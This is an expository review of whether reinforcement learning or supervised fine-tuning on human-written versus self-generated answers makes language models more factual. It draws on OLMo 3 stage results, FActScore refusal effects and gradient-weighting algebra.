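# Own outputs or human-written answers: how training data confuses comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on factuality

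## What is being compared, and how the training data can mislead

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word of a text, using an enormous body of writing. In this stage, called pre-training, the model absorbs a good deal of factual knowledge, but it does not yet answer questions dependably. It may follow a question with more questions, as some texts do. Developers therefore train it further, mostly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given target answers word by word. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

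Models trained with RL and models trained with SFT both hallucinate, meaning they present false factual statements as true. Several researchers have argued that RL leaves a model more truthful than SFT does. This is hard to test because the two methods usually differ in training text as well as algorithm. SFT mostly uses text written by people or another model, which may state facts the model never learned, while RL uses the model's own text. If the RL model makes fewer false claims, the difference in text may be the reason.

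### One question under each method

For example, a model might be asked "Who founded this small museum?" when the true answer is Ada Brandt (an invented name), whom the pre-training texts hardly mention.

Under SFT, a contractor looks the museum up and writes a demonstration: "Ada Brandt founded it in 1961." Training then raises the probability of exactly those words after that question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the two objectives side by side. In words, with π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x, they are:

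- SFT: minimise the average of −log π(y | x) over the pairs (x, y) in a fixed dataset.
- RL: maximise the average reward r(x, y) over answers y that the model itself samples from π.

Nothing in the SFT objective registers whether the model had any means of knowing Brandt's name.

Under RL, nobody supplies an answer. Suppose the model samples eight answers, of which seven give wrong names, including Karl Meyer, and one says "I don't know who founded it." The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal (an answer in which the model declines or admits ignorance) and −1 for a false one. GRPO, an RL algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each sample with the average of its group, here −0.875. The refusal scores well above that average and each wrong name slightly below it, so training shifts probability towards the refusal. With a cruder reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for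 everything else, all eight samples score 0 and the question has no effect on training. Neither reward reinforces "Ada Brandt", because no sample contained the name.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, illustrates where the training text comes from. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations for SFT and ranked sets of four to nine model outputs. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. The RL stage started from the SFT model and used 31,000 prompts with no human-written answers. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, discouraged the model from drifting away from the SFT model.

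Other methods combine these elements. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents it as a way to learn from preferences without RL. The loss is the same whoever wrote the answers. In one pair, the model could have written both the preferred answer, "I don't know", and the rejected one, "Karl Meyer". In another, the preferred answer could be "Ada Brandt", written by a contractor, and the rejected one again "Karl Meyer". Only the second pair contains a fact the model lacks.

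Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is SFT on samples from the model itself that a person or program has judged correct. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) applied it to mathematics, keeping the sampled solutions that reached the right answer. Such a dataset would exclude the museum question, since none of the eight samples was right.

When the model generates its data also matters. *DeepSeekMath* classifies RFT and DPO as offline methods, and GRPO and an online form of RFT as online methods. An offline method can use static own data, which the model wrote once before training, while an online method uses on-policy data, which is sampled from the current version of the model.

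### Why a true answer might teach a model to make things up

The best-known argument that SFT itself causes hallucination comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman described a pre-trained network as holding a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on the graph. A training pair that gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction is harmless, because the network only learns to output a fact already in the graph. But if a pair asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the answer, *Solo*, is missing from the graph, then on Schulman's account the pair trains the network to make things up, even though the answer is true.

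The people who write demonstrations cannot easily avoid this, because they do not know what is in the graph. Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the answers, for example when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's output. As a remedy, he proposed using SFT to show the model what hedging or admitting an error looks like, and then RL to teach it when to do so.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spelled out the argument and called it provable, which is too strong. Goldberg grants that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may just memorise the question and answer, and that this does no harm. The training is harmful if the model generalises from many such pairs to producing an answer whether or not it knows one. Whether the model memorises or generalises in this way is an empirical question. One reader of Goldberg's post suggested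 that if fine-tuning changes all of a network's weights, it might add *Solo* to the graph, much as pre-training would have done. Later experiments found that SFT on unknown facts makes models less accurate, though *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the damage to forgetting old facts rather than to a learned habit of guessing.

Leo Gao had made a more general argument in 2021 that needs no knowledge graph. Suppose a model imitates an expert perfectly. The expert has looked up the museum, and so states the founder's name without hedging. The model must state a name just as flatly and just as often, but it has only a probability distribution over candidates. Let h be the hidden information, here the founder's identity. Since P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), imitating the expert is equivalent to drawing a guess h at random from the model's prior beliefs and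 then writing as though the guess had been checked. If fifty names seem equally plausible, the model states one of them as confidently as the expert would and is wrong at least 49 times in 50.

So in Gao's view, a model becomes overconfident when it successfully imitates a demonstrator who knows more than it does. If the demonstrator knows less, the model will hedge about things it knows. Gao expected RL to do better, because a model that is consistently too sure or too unsure of itself gets less reward, but warned that a badly designed reward causes other problems. Schulman had a similar worry about human raters, who approve of what sounds right.

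In both arguments, the problem comes from a difference between what the writer of an answer knows and what the model trained on it knows. That difference disappears, or nearly disappears, when the model is trained on its own answers, whichever algorithm is used. Much of the case for RL is therefore a case for training a model on its own answers.

### Unknown facts, and what "familiar" can mean

An unknown fact is a true statement that the model cannot reliably produce from its own memory before fine-tuning. Researchers set different thresholds for "reliably". In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they took the model's single most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown only if all 170 answers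 were wrong, so one lucky guess made a fact known. Even on this lenient test, 36% of the facts in their question set were unknown. For example, when the model was asked where Benedict is located, its answers were Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the correct answer is Hubbard County.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split whole written answers into single claims. They had another model write five questions about each claim, then sampled two replies per question from the model under study. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting reply and no more than two drew a contradicting one. They ran this test on crowd-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset that developers use for SFT. The small model Qwen3-4B knew 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge and did not know the other fifth or so, which makes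 the museum case fairly ordinary.

Researchers often describe training text as "familiar" or "unfamiliar" to a model, and the word covers three different properties. The wording may be probable, in that the model would readily have written it. The content may be known, in the sense just defined. Or the content may be true. These properties come apart easily:

| Answer in the training data | Probable wording? | Known content? | True content? |
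|---|---|---|---|
| "Karl Meyer founded it", a fluent invention by the model | yes | no | no |
| "Ada Brandt founded it", from the contractor | no | no | yes |
| An oddly phrased sentence by the contractor about the town, which the model always names correctly | no | yes | yes |
| A mistake about the museum that the model repeats however one asks | yes | yes, as a fixed false belief | no |

The distinction matters in practice because the usual remedies use one property as a proxy for another. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaces human-written answers to factual prompts with the model's own. This treats anything the model writes as known, but Becker and colleagues point out that an answer may be invented or may repeat something false the model learned. They also examine a filter that keeps only claims to which the model assigns high probability. That probability also depends on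 phrasing, so the filter can discard a known fact because it is worded unusually. Below, "familiarity" refers only to known content.

### Two differences at once

Suppose an experimenter trains one copy of a model by SFT on contractors' answers and another by RL on its own samples, and the RL copy makes fewer false claims. The copies differ in training algorithm, but also in who wrote the answers, and so in how many facts unknown to the model the answers contained. If Schulman and Gao are right, SFT on unknown facts increases hallucination, so this second difference could change the outcome even if the choice of algorithm had no effect. That makes it a confound, which a difference in spelling, for example, would not be. While the confound is present, the experimenter cannot credit the result to the algorithm.

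A natural objection is that sampling from the model is part of what RL is. Jiang and colleagues reserve the term for training in which the model learns from its own current output. On that definition, asking how RL would perform without the model's own samples makes no sense.

The objection holds for a developer choosing between two finished recipes, who should look at the total difference and need not care which ingredient produced it. It does not help anyone who wants to know why the recipes differ, or whether SFT could get the same benefit with fewer resources. The ingredients can also be separated in practice, since RFT is SFT on the model's own samples, and DPO can take its preferred answers from outside the model. The terms are used loosely as well. Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as RL, and Lin and colleagues use DPO as their substitute for RL. It is better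 to ask about the effect of each ingredient separately than to compare "RL" with "SFT".

One effect comes from facts the model doesn't know. To isolate it, an experimenter uses SFT throughout, keeps the style of the answers the same, and varies only how many of the claims the model knows. Becker and colleagues can do this with their method, Recall Rewrite, in which a second model deletes the unknown claims from human-written answers without changing their structure or style.

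Another comparison tests the effect of training a model on its own outputs. It keeps the training method fixed and replaces human-written answers with answers sampled from the model. This removes most of the facts the model doesn't know, but it also makes the wording more probable under the model, may change the length of the answers, and introduces the model's own mistakes. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the model already knowing the facts. Samples drawn during training may also have a different effect from a fixed set drawn beforehand.

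The remaining difference comes from the reward and the update rule. Given the same eight answers about the museum, one can train the model to imitate all of them, to imitate only those that pass a check, or to make the wrong names less likely.

These effects need not add up to the total. Goldberg notes that RL cannot reinforce "I don't know" if the model never samples it, and suggests starting with some SFT on examples of admitting ignorance. In that case, how much the reward helps depends on which answers the earlier SFT taught the model to produce.

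### Measuring factuality when a model can refuse

Much of the evidence on long answers uses *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which breaks an answer into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks each against a reference source such as Wikipedia. An answer's score is the fraction of its facts that are supported. A model's FActScore is the average score over its answers, and in the original definition this average excludes prompts the model doesn't answer.

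That condition matters because declining hard prompts can raise a model's score. Suppose a model writes ten biographies, five of famous people with 90% of the facts supported and five of obscure people with 20%. It scores 55. If it is then trained to decline the obscure five, it scores 90 with no more knowledge than before. Min and colleagues warned that a model that abstains often, or writes fewer facts, may score higher. In their tests, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and InstructGPT 42.5, but ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%.

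Becker and colleagues instead count each refusal as a fully supported answer, which makes the effect larger. On 500 biographies, their model scored 34.1 with 4 refusals after ordinary SFT on human-written answers. After SFT on the same answers with the unknown claims removed, it scored 76.4 with 252 refusals, which contribute about 50 of those 76 points. Averaging only over the people each model wrote about, as in the original definition, gives scores of roughly 34 and 52. Even that gap overstates the cautious model's advantage, because almost all its refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated. The number of supported claims also dropped from 5,061 to 2,561.

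Refusing to answer is a legitimate way to improve a factuality score. A model that declines to name the museum's founder makes one fewer false statement, which is what Schulman hoped RL would achieve. But it has not learned who Ada Brandt was. A reader needs the number of refusals and the number of supported claims, as well as the FActScore, to tell whether a model learned when to stop or recalls more.

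## What released models show before and after reinforcement learning

Most developers publish only the finished model, so outsiders cannot test the version from before RL. But the Allen Institute for AI published the weights of its OLMo 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after RL. Becker and colleagues tested the factuality of all three versions of the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

Becker and colleagues used two sets of 500 prompts. The Bios prompts are requests for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and each claim is checked against the person's page. The WildHalu prompts are questions about real things and people from fields such as computing, finance and geography. About half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page, so the evidence comes from Google Search. Becker and colleagues also trained two models of their own from the same OLMo base by SFT, one on the original Open Assistant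 answers and the other on those answers after Recall Rewrite had removed the unknown claims.

In the table, FActScore again counts refusals as fully supported. The "answered only" column excludes refusals and is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Bios: refusals | Bios: supported claims | Bios: share of claims supported | Bios: FActScore | Bios: answered only | WildHalu: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
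| OLMo 3 after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 34.7 | 34 | 75.6 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 66.3 | 44 | 76.5 |
| OLMo 3 after RL | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 72.4 | 49 | 78.4 |
| Becker: plain SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 35.2 | 35 | 75.8 |
| Becker: SFT on known facts | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 56.6 | 43 | 82.5 |

### How much of the gain is refusal

On biographies, OLMo's FActScore more than doubles between SFT and RL, rising by 37.7 points, while its refusals increase from 9 to 229.

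If the SFT model declined to write about another 220 people and its other biographies stayed the same, refusals alone would raise its score. Choosing those people at random would replace answers that average about 34 with refusals that count as 100, adding about 29 points. Choosing people about whom it mostly makes things up would add more. If only 14% of its claims about those 220 people were supported on average, the refusals would produce the entire 37.7-point gain. That is quite possible for obscure people, since the model averages only 34 overall. Refusals could therefore account for between about three-quarters and all of the gain, unless the model mainly declined to write about people it knew well.

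However, the model also changed in a way that declining to write about some people cannot explain. The total number of supported claims rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, even though the model wrote biographies of about 220 fewer people. The biographies it still wrote must therefore contain more supported claims than before, partly because they were a little longer (about 35 claims each, up from 31). The number of unsupported claims fell from roughly 10,500 to 4,500, which is an improvement for readers whatever the cause.

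Most of the score increase came before RL. DPO raised the score from 34.7 to 66.3 and produced nearly all the refusals. RL added 6.1 points and 29 refusals. If the RL model also refused to answer about everyone the DPO model had refused to answer about, the extra refusals explain between 3.3 and 5.8 of those 6.1 points. Anyone who compares only the first and last versions will attribute DPO's effects to RL.

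Scores on WildHalu change little after RL. FActScore rises from 75.6 to 78.4, or by about 2 points when refusals are excluded, and the share of supported claims rises from 77.9% to 78.5%. The SFT model already got most of its claims right on these prompts, so it had less to gain from declining to answer, and even after RL it declined only 29 prompts.

The developers' own figures are less favorable to RL. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, gives accuracy after each stage on PopQA, a set of short questions mostly about obscure people and things. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% after SFT, 20.7% after DPO and 14.1% after RL. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 23.7%, 28.5% and 25.0% at the same stages. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, so a model that only replaced wrong answers with refusals would keep the same accuracy. The drop after DPO therefore means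 that RL made the models lose some correct answers, either because they forgot the facts or because they declined questions they could have answered.

### A similar gain from SFT alone

Becker and colleagues trained their plain SFT model on about 3,500 examples, while OLMo's official SFT stage drew on more than two million prompts. The much larger dataset did not make the model more factual on biographies or WildHalu. The plain SFT model scores 35.2 on biographies and 75.8 on WildHalu, and OLMo scores 34.7 and 75.6 after its official SFT stage.

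Removing the unknown claims produced a model that scored 82.5 on WildHalu, above every official version of OLMo. It still leads the RL version, 81 to 77, when refusals are left out. On biographies it scored 56.6, well above plain SFT but below both the DPO and RL versions. Its supported claims on biographies also fell by 30%, from 5,347 to 3,730, while OLMo ended with slightly more than it started with.

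So a developer can get a gain of roughly this size without RL by changing the content of the SFT answers. This does not show that OLMo improved for the same reason. The rewriting also turned 292 training answers into refusals, so the model saw direct examples of declining to answer. Becker and colleagues did not test whether their gains would add to those from RL aimed at factuality.

### Reasoning models and the facts they can reach

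Pairs of released models provide another kind of evidence. Several developers release both an "instruct" model, which answers directly, and a "reasoning" model, which was trained, largely through RL, to write out a long chain of thought first. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, compared eight such pairs from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families. They tested the models on 5,000 PopQA questions, 94 multiple-choice questions about the meaning of patent codes, and MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test on medical codes. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers scored its most frequent answer.

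Each question came with one of three prompts. The direct prompt asked for the answer alone, and a second allowed a free explanation. A structured prompt told the model to recall related facts first, or to work down the code's hierarchy from chapter to category to the code itself. Averaged over the eight pairs, the reasoning models led by these margins, in percentage points:

| Test | Direct prompt | Free explanation | Structured prompt |
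|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Patent codes | 8 | 5 | under 1 |
| MedConceptsQA | 16 | 13 | 2 |

With the direct prompt, the reasoning model scored higher than the instruct model in every pair on every test, except that DeepSeek-V3.1's two versions tied on PopQA. The largest gap on PopQA was in the Qwen2.5-32B pair, where the reasoning model scored 38.6% and the instruct model 25.2%. The structured prompt roughly halved that gap, and on the medical codes it put three of the eight instruct models ahead. But on PopQA it widened the lead of Kimi-K2's reasoning version from 7.3 to 8.6 points.

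Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instruct models contain many of these facts but have not learned to retrieve them, as the reasoning models have. The results mostly support this, since a prompt cannot supply the meaning of a medical code. However, the closing of the gap is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the structured prompt made some reasoning models worse. On the medical codes, it raised the instruct version of Qwen3-235B from 54.2% to 63.1% but lowered the reasoning version from 64.1% to 58.0%. When each version uses its best prompt, the reasoning version still leads by 65.6% to 63.1%.

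The Qwen2.5-32B comparison also included a third model, trained by SFT to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. With the direct prompt, it scored 37.5% on the medical codes, no better than the instruct model's 37.9% and well below the reasoning model's 48.2%. In a sample of 40 of its wrong answers, it often wrote words such as "wait", as if correcting itself, but then kept its first guess. These results are consistent with the idea that the source of the training text matters.

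These are gains in recall, which differs from truthfulness. An accuracy score treats a false answer the same as "I don't know", so a reasoning model could recall more facts and still hallucinate more when recall fails. The pairs also don't isolate the effect of RL. Zhang and colleagues call the comparisons observational because each released model may combine several kinds of training, and they ran separate training experiments to test RL itself.

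### InstructGPT, where RL made one measure worse

The contrast between refusing and recalling is recent, but earlier work also found mixed results. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarising a text. Contractors judged that InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the pre-trained model behind it.

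That comparison leaves out the SFT model in between. A table in OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), includes it. Combining models of all sizes, the table lists hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% after RL. The two published rates for InstructGPT differ, but both are more than double the SFT model's. On this measure, RL reversed over a quarter of the improvement from SFT.

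TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gave the opposite result. GPT-3 scored 22.4%, the SFT model 20.6% and InstructGPT 41.3%. When instructed to say "I have no comment" if unsure, the RL models tended to give that answer, while GPT-3 more often confidently stated something false.

The two tests require different things of the model. A contractor who summarises a text works from the same text as the model, so the summary will rarely include facts the model lacks. Schulman's and Gao's arguments therefore give no reason to expect much harm from SFT in that setting, and the SFT model did well. Their arguments don't explain why the model hallucinated more after RL, but the reward might. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, and asked contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A reward model trained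 on rankings that put helpfulness first might favour a fuller summary over a strictly faithful one, though OpenAI's figures cannot confirm that it did.

### What else changes between two released models

OLMo's training stages differ in almost everything that could affect factuality, including the source of the training text. Many of the SFT answers come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. In many of the DPO pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. OLMo learns mainly from its own text only in the RL stage. The biggest gain on biographies therefore came from a stage that relied largely on other models' writing, which complicates any simple claim that a model becomes factual by learning from itself. If the large Qwen model declined some questions on which the small one invented an answer, the pairs would directly teach OLMo to refuse.

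The number of prompts also changes, from over two million for SFT to about 260,000 for DPO and 172,000 for RL, and so does the training goal. For about 71% of the RL prompts, the reward was for correct mathematics, working code or following explicit constraints. The rest were general chat, where a judge model scored the answers, sometimes against a reference answer. Any effect RL had on the biographies was therefore largely a side effect of training for other goals. The developers then chose the final version based on average test score, answer length and an informal "vibe test".

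There is also no standard order of stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how further training changes what models do with their knowledge, lists OLMo 2 as going through SFT, DPO and then RL, while Apertus 1.5, another open model, had RL before DPO. The order can affect whether RL raises or lowers a score. In tests on the reasoning version of OLMo 3, *Olmo 3* reports that RL straight after SFT lowered the score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 45.8 to 42.7, while RL after DPO raised it from 48.6 to 50.2. These are single runs, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

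*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to a single SFT version of OLMo 2 and changed only the dataset of preference pairs. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 48.6 to 50.2 with one dataset and to 58.2 with another, so the size of the gain depended on the choice of data.

The OLMo 3 developers used the same preferred answers, from Qwen3 32B, with two training methods. The model started with an average of 70.3 across ten tests. Further SFT on those answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO, which trained the model to prefer them over a smaller model's answers, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The method made a large difference, although DPO also had the rejected answers to learn from. The ten tests cover mathematics, code, reasoning and general knowledge, and none measures how often a model makes things up.

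## What theory predicts for own outputs and external text

Comparing the stages of a released model cannot isolate the effect of training a model on its own text, because the stages differ in too many other ways. We can isolate part of that effect with some short algebra, by calculating how strongly each method pushes the model towards an answer it rarely gives.

### How reinforcement learning weights an answer

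Take a question with one correct answer, and let p be the probability that the model gives it. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps along a gradient (∇), the direction that raises some quantity fastest. SFT on the correct answer minimises −log p, so it follows ∇log p. RL with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else maximises the average reward, which is simply p, so it follows ∇p. By the chain rule:

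∇p = p × ∇log p

RL and SFT update the model in the same direction, but RL multiplies the update by p, the probability that the model already gives the correct answer. If the model gives that answer once in 500 attempts, it counts for 1/500 as much under RL as under SFT. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the same relation in reverse, with a weight of 1/p on likelihood training relative to RL.

For this simple reward, the factor p comes from sampling the model's own outputs, not from the RL algorithm. A developer could run SFT on the model's own correct answers, drawing fresh samples at every step and keeping every correct one. The answer would then enter the training data in proportion to p, and the average push would be p × ∇log p, as in RL.

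If several wordings count as correct, p is their combined probability, and RL shifts the model towards the correct wordings it is already most likely to produce. SFT on a contractor's answer also shifts the model towards the contractor's phrasing.

GRPO changes the weight, because it divides each sample's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a very large group the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each sample's score is (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)), as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) sets out. Subtracting p leaves the average gradient unchanged, because no update can make every answer more probable at once. Dividing by the standard deviation gives:

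∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p/(1 − p)) × ∇log p

The weight still falls towards zero for answers the model almost never gives, but more slowly than p does. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) concludes that GRPO still optimises the probability of a correct answer, but on a different scale.

Groups are small in practice, and the large-group formula overstates the weight of rare answers in small groups. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) derives the exact weight for a group of any size. With 16 samples, this weight is always between about 1.9p and 3.9p.

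### A barely known fact and a well-known one

Suppose the model names Ada Brandt as the museum's founder with probability 0.002 and names the founder of a more famous museum with probability 0.8.

SFT trains on the contractor's answer about Brandt with full weight on every pass, whether or not the model could have produced it. RL can reinforce the name only if it turns up in a sample. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 samples, which *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) calls pass@16, is 1 − 0.998¹⁶, or about 3%. In the other 97% of groups, every reward is 0, and by the convention that *GradAlign* (2026) describes, a group with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. When the name turns up once, GRPO gives that sample a score of 3.9 and each wrong answer −0.26. This strongly reinforces the name, but it happens too rarely to have much effect overall.

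For the famous museum, about 97% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. In a typical group, with 13 right and 3 wrong, each right answer scores 0.48 and each wrong one −2.1. The average weights on ∇log p are:

| Method | p = 0.002 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the given answer | 1 | 1 |
| RL on average reward | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 0.045 | 2.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 0.008 | 1.9 |

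The absolute sizes mean little, since developers choose a separate learning rate for each method. The comparison that matters is between the two facts within each method, and it also depends on the size of ∇log p. If the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), SFT raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out. SFT therefore pushes about five times as hard on the barely known founder as on the well-known one. RL on average reward instead pushes 80 times as hard on the well-known founder, and GRPO with 16 samples pushes about 50 times as hard.

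If Schulman is right that training on unknown facts teaches a model to make things up, SFT on contractors' answers concentrates on the harmful examples, while RL gives them almost no weight. The algebra doesn't show that these examples are harmful.

Reasoning researchers see the small weight as a defect. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes ∇log p as a series, ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 and so on, and shows that ordinary RL keeps only the first term. That term makes up 80% of the full gradient at p = 0.8 but only 0.2% at p = 0.002. On a hard mathematics problem, the model therefore learns little from the rare successes that could teach it most. On an obscure fact, the small weight may protect the model from a bad lesson, but the model also hardly learns the fact.

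### Testing the idea with probability-weighted SFT

If familiarity explained the whole advantage of RL, a developer could keep the contractors' answers, multiply the loss on each by p, and get a model as factual as one trained by RL.

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). They rewrote the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled the answers itself, which introduces a weight of 1/p. They argue that this weight makes training unstable when p is small, and they cancel it by multiplying the loss by p. The size of the weight can make the instability look worse than it is. At p = 0.002 the weight is 500, but the model would sample the answer only once in 500 tries, so the weight averages 1 per sample. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes that the ordinary SFT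 gradient on the model's output scores stays bounded.

The same analogy with RL can lead to a different fix. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to recommend subtracting the model's current success rate from the reward, which gives a weight of 1 − p. For the Ada Brandt answer, DFT would use a weight of 0.002 and this method would use 0.998. The weights differ because DFT copies the effect of sampling from the model, while this method copies RL's comparison with an average reward.

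DFT also differs from the algebra above in weighting each token separately. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has an overall probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so weighting by the probability of the whole answer would stop training. When Wu and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model's average score on five mathematics tests barely changed, from 15.92 to 15.75. Weighting by token raised it to 31.58.

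The difference could matter for facts. If each token is weighted separately, the name in "Ada Brandt founded it in 1961" would get almost no weight, but "founded it in" would get a lot. The model could then learn the contractor's confident phrasing without learning the fact, which is close to the habit Schulman warned about. Weighting by the whole answer would suppress both the phrasing and the fact.

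In mathematics, DFT on outside solutions averaged 31.58, close to the 32.00 of GRPO, an RL method. Ordinary SFT on the same solutions averaged 18.01. RFT, which used the model's own correct solutions without weighting, reached 23.97, so using the model's own text closed less than half of the gap between SFT and GRPO. DFT on the model's own correct solutions reached 35.43. These results come from one small model that already had a lot of mathematical knowledge.

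*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested an essentially equivalent method on subjects that models know less well. It estimated how much a model already knew from the average probability of the training tokens before training. The puzzles in the table ask the model to read words drawn in large letters made of text characters. The last two columns give average accuracy for mathematics and medicine, and exact matches for the puzzles.

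| Subject | Average token probability | Model | Ordinary SFT | Probability-weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | about 0.5 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Letter puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 0.0% |

Weighting by p should produce this pattern, because it removes nearly all of the training signal when p is near zero almost everywhere. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a problem because a low probability can mean either that the training answer is bad or that the model lacks knowledge the training is supposed to supply, and weighting by p treats both cases alike.

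DFT also did poorly on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports poor results for DFT in a separate comparison and suggests that it may help only in certain domains.

### Whether the weighting makes models more factual

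A few studies of SFT weighted by familiarity went beyond accuracy and used measures closer to factuality.

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, so every biographical fact was unknown to the model. They tested its knowledge of the invented authors with multiple-choice questions. They also measured how its scores changed on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and on HaluEval, where the model must pick out the hallucinated answer from a pair.

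| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on TruthfulQA | Change on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −13.9 | −9.8 |
| DFT | 55.8% | −4.9 | +2.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +3.3 |

DFT avoided most of the damage, as the familiarity argument predicts, but it also taught the model almost nothing about the authors. FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, fits that argument less well. It keeps the ordinary SFT loss but takes smaller steps on batches where the loss is high. With FINCH, the model learned as many new facts as under ordinary SFT, with less damage on both tests than under DFT. In this experiment, then, learning unknown facts was not harmful in itself, and the damage depended mostly on the size of the steps. However, both tests measure whether a model recognises false statements, which may differ from how often it writes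 them.

DFT also made the model's stated confidence less reliable. Prashant and colleagues asked the model how confident it was in its TruthfulQA answers and compared this with whether the answers were right. The error grew by 6.7 points under DFT, even though the model had learned so little, and by 14.7 under ordinary SFT. One possible cause is that DFT reinforces itself, since a token that becomes more probable also gets more weight at the next step. *PriFT* (2026) shows that DFT quickly pushes many likely tokens towards a probability of 1 while unlikely ones stay near zero. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT eventually puts all the probability on one token. If 60% of the training answers use "founded" at some point and 40% use "established", DFT would end up always choosing "founded", while ordinary SFT would settle near those proportions.

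*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested a weighting that is closer to the algebra because it applies to whole answers. The researchers sampled five answers per question before training and weighted each training example from one-sixth if the model was never right to 1 if it was always right. Llama 3.2-3B's average accuracy on three sets of factual questions was 38.0% after ordinary SFT and 39.2% after weighted SFT. Neither version had learned to say "I don't know", so wrong answers fell by only about one percentage point. Training only on questions the model already knew lowered average accuracy to about 37%.

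The weighting mattered more when the researchers also taught the model to add an "I don't know" marker after answers it was unsure of. On one question set, the model needlessly added the marker to 11% of its correct answers with familiarity weights and 22% with equal weights.

For long answers, Becker and colleagues provide evidence from a filter that deletes claims below a probability threshold from the training answers, and so acts as an all-or-nothing weight. Compared with ordinary SFT on the full answers, the filter raised the share of supported claims in Qwen3-4B's biographies from 36.0% to 45.1%, and on WildHalu from 76.6% to 81.2%. Refusals do not explain the gains, because the model declined only 3 of the 500 biographies and none of the WildHalu prompts. In the biographies, it wrote about as many supported claims as it did after ordinary SFT (5,043 against 5,061), while unsupported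 claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 6,100.

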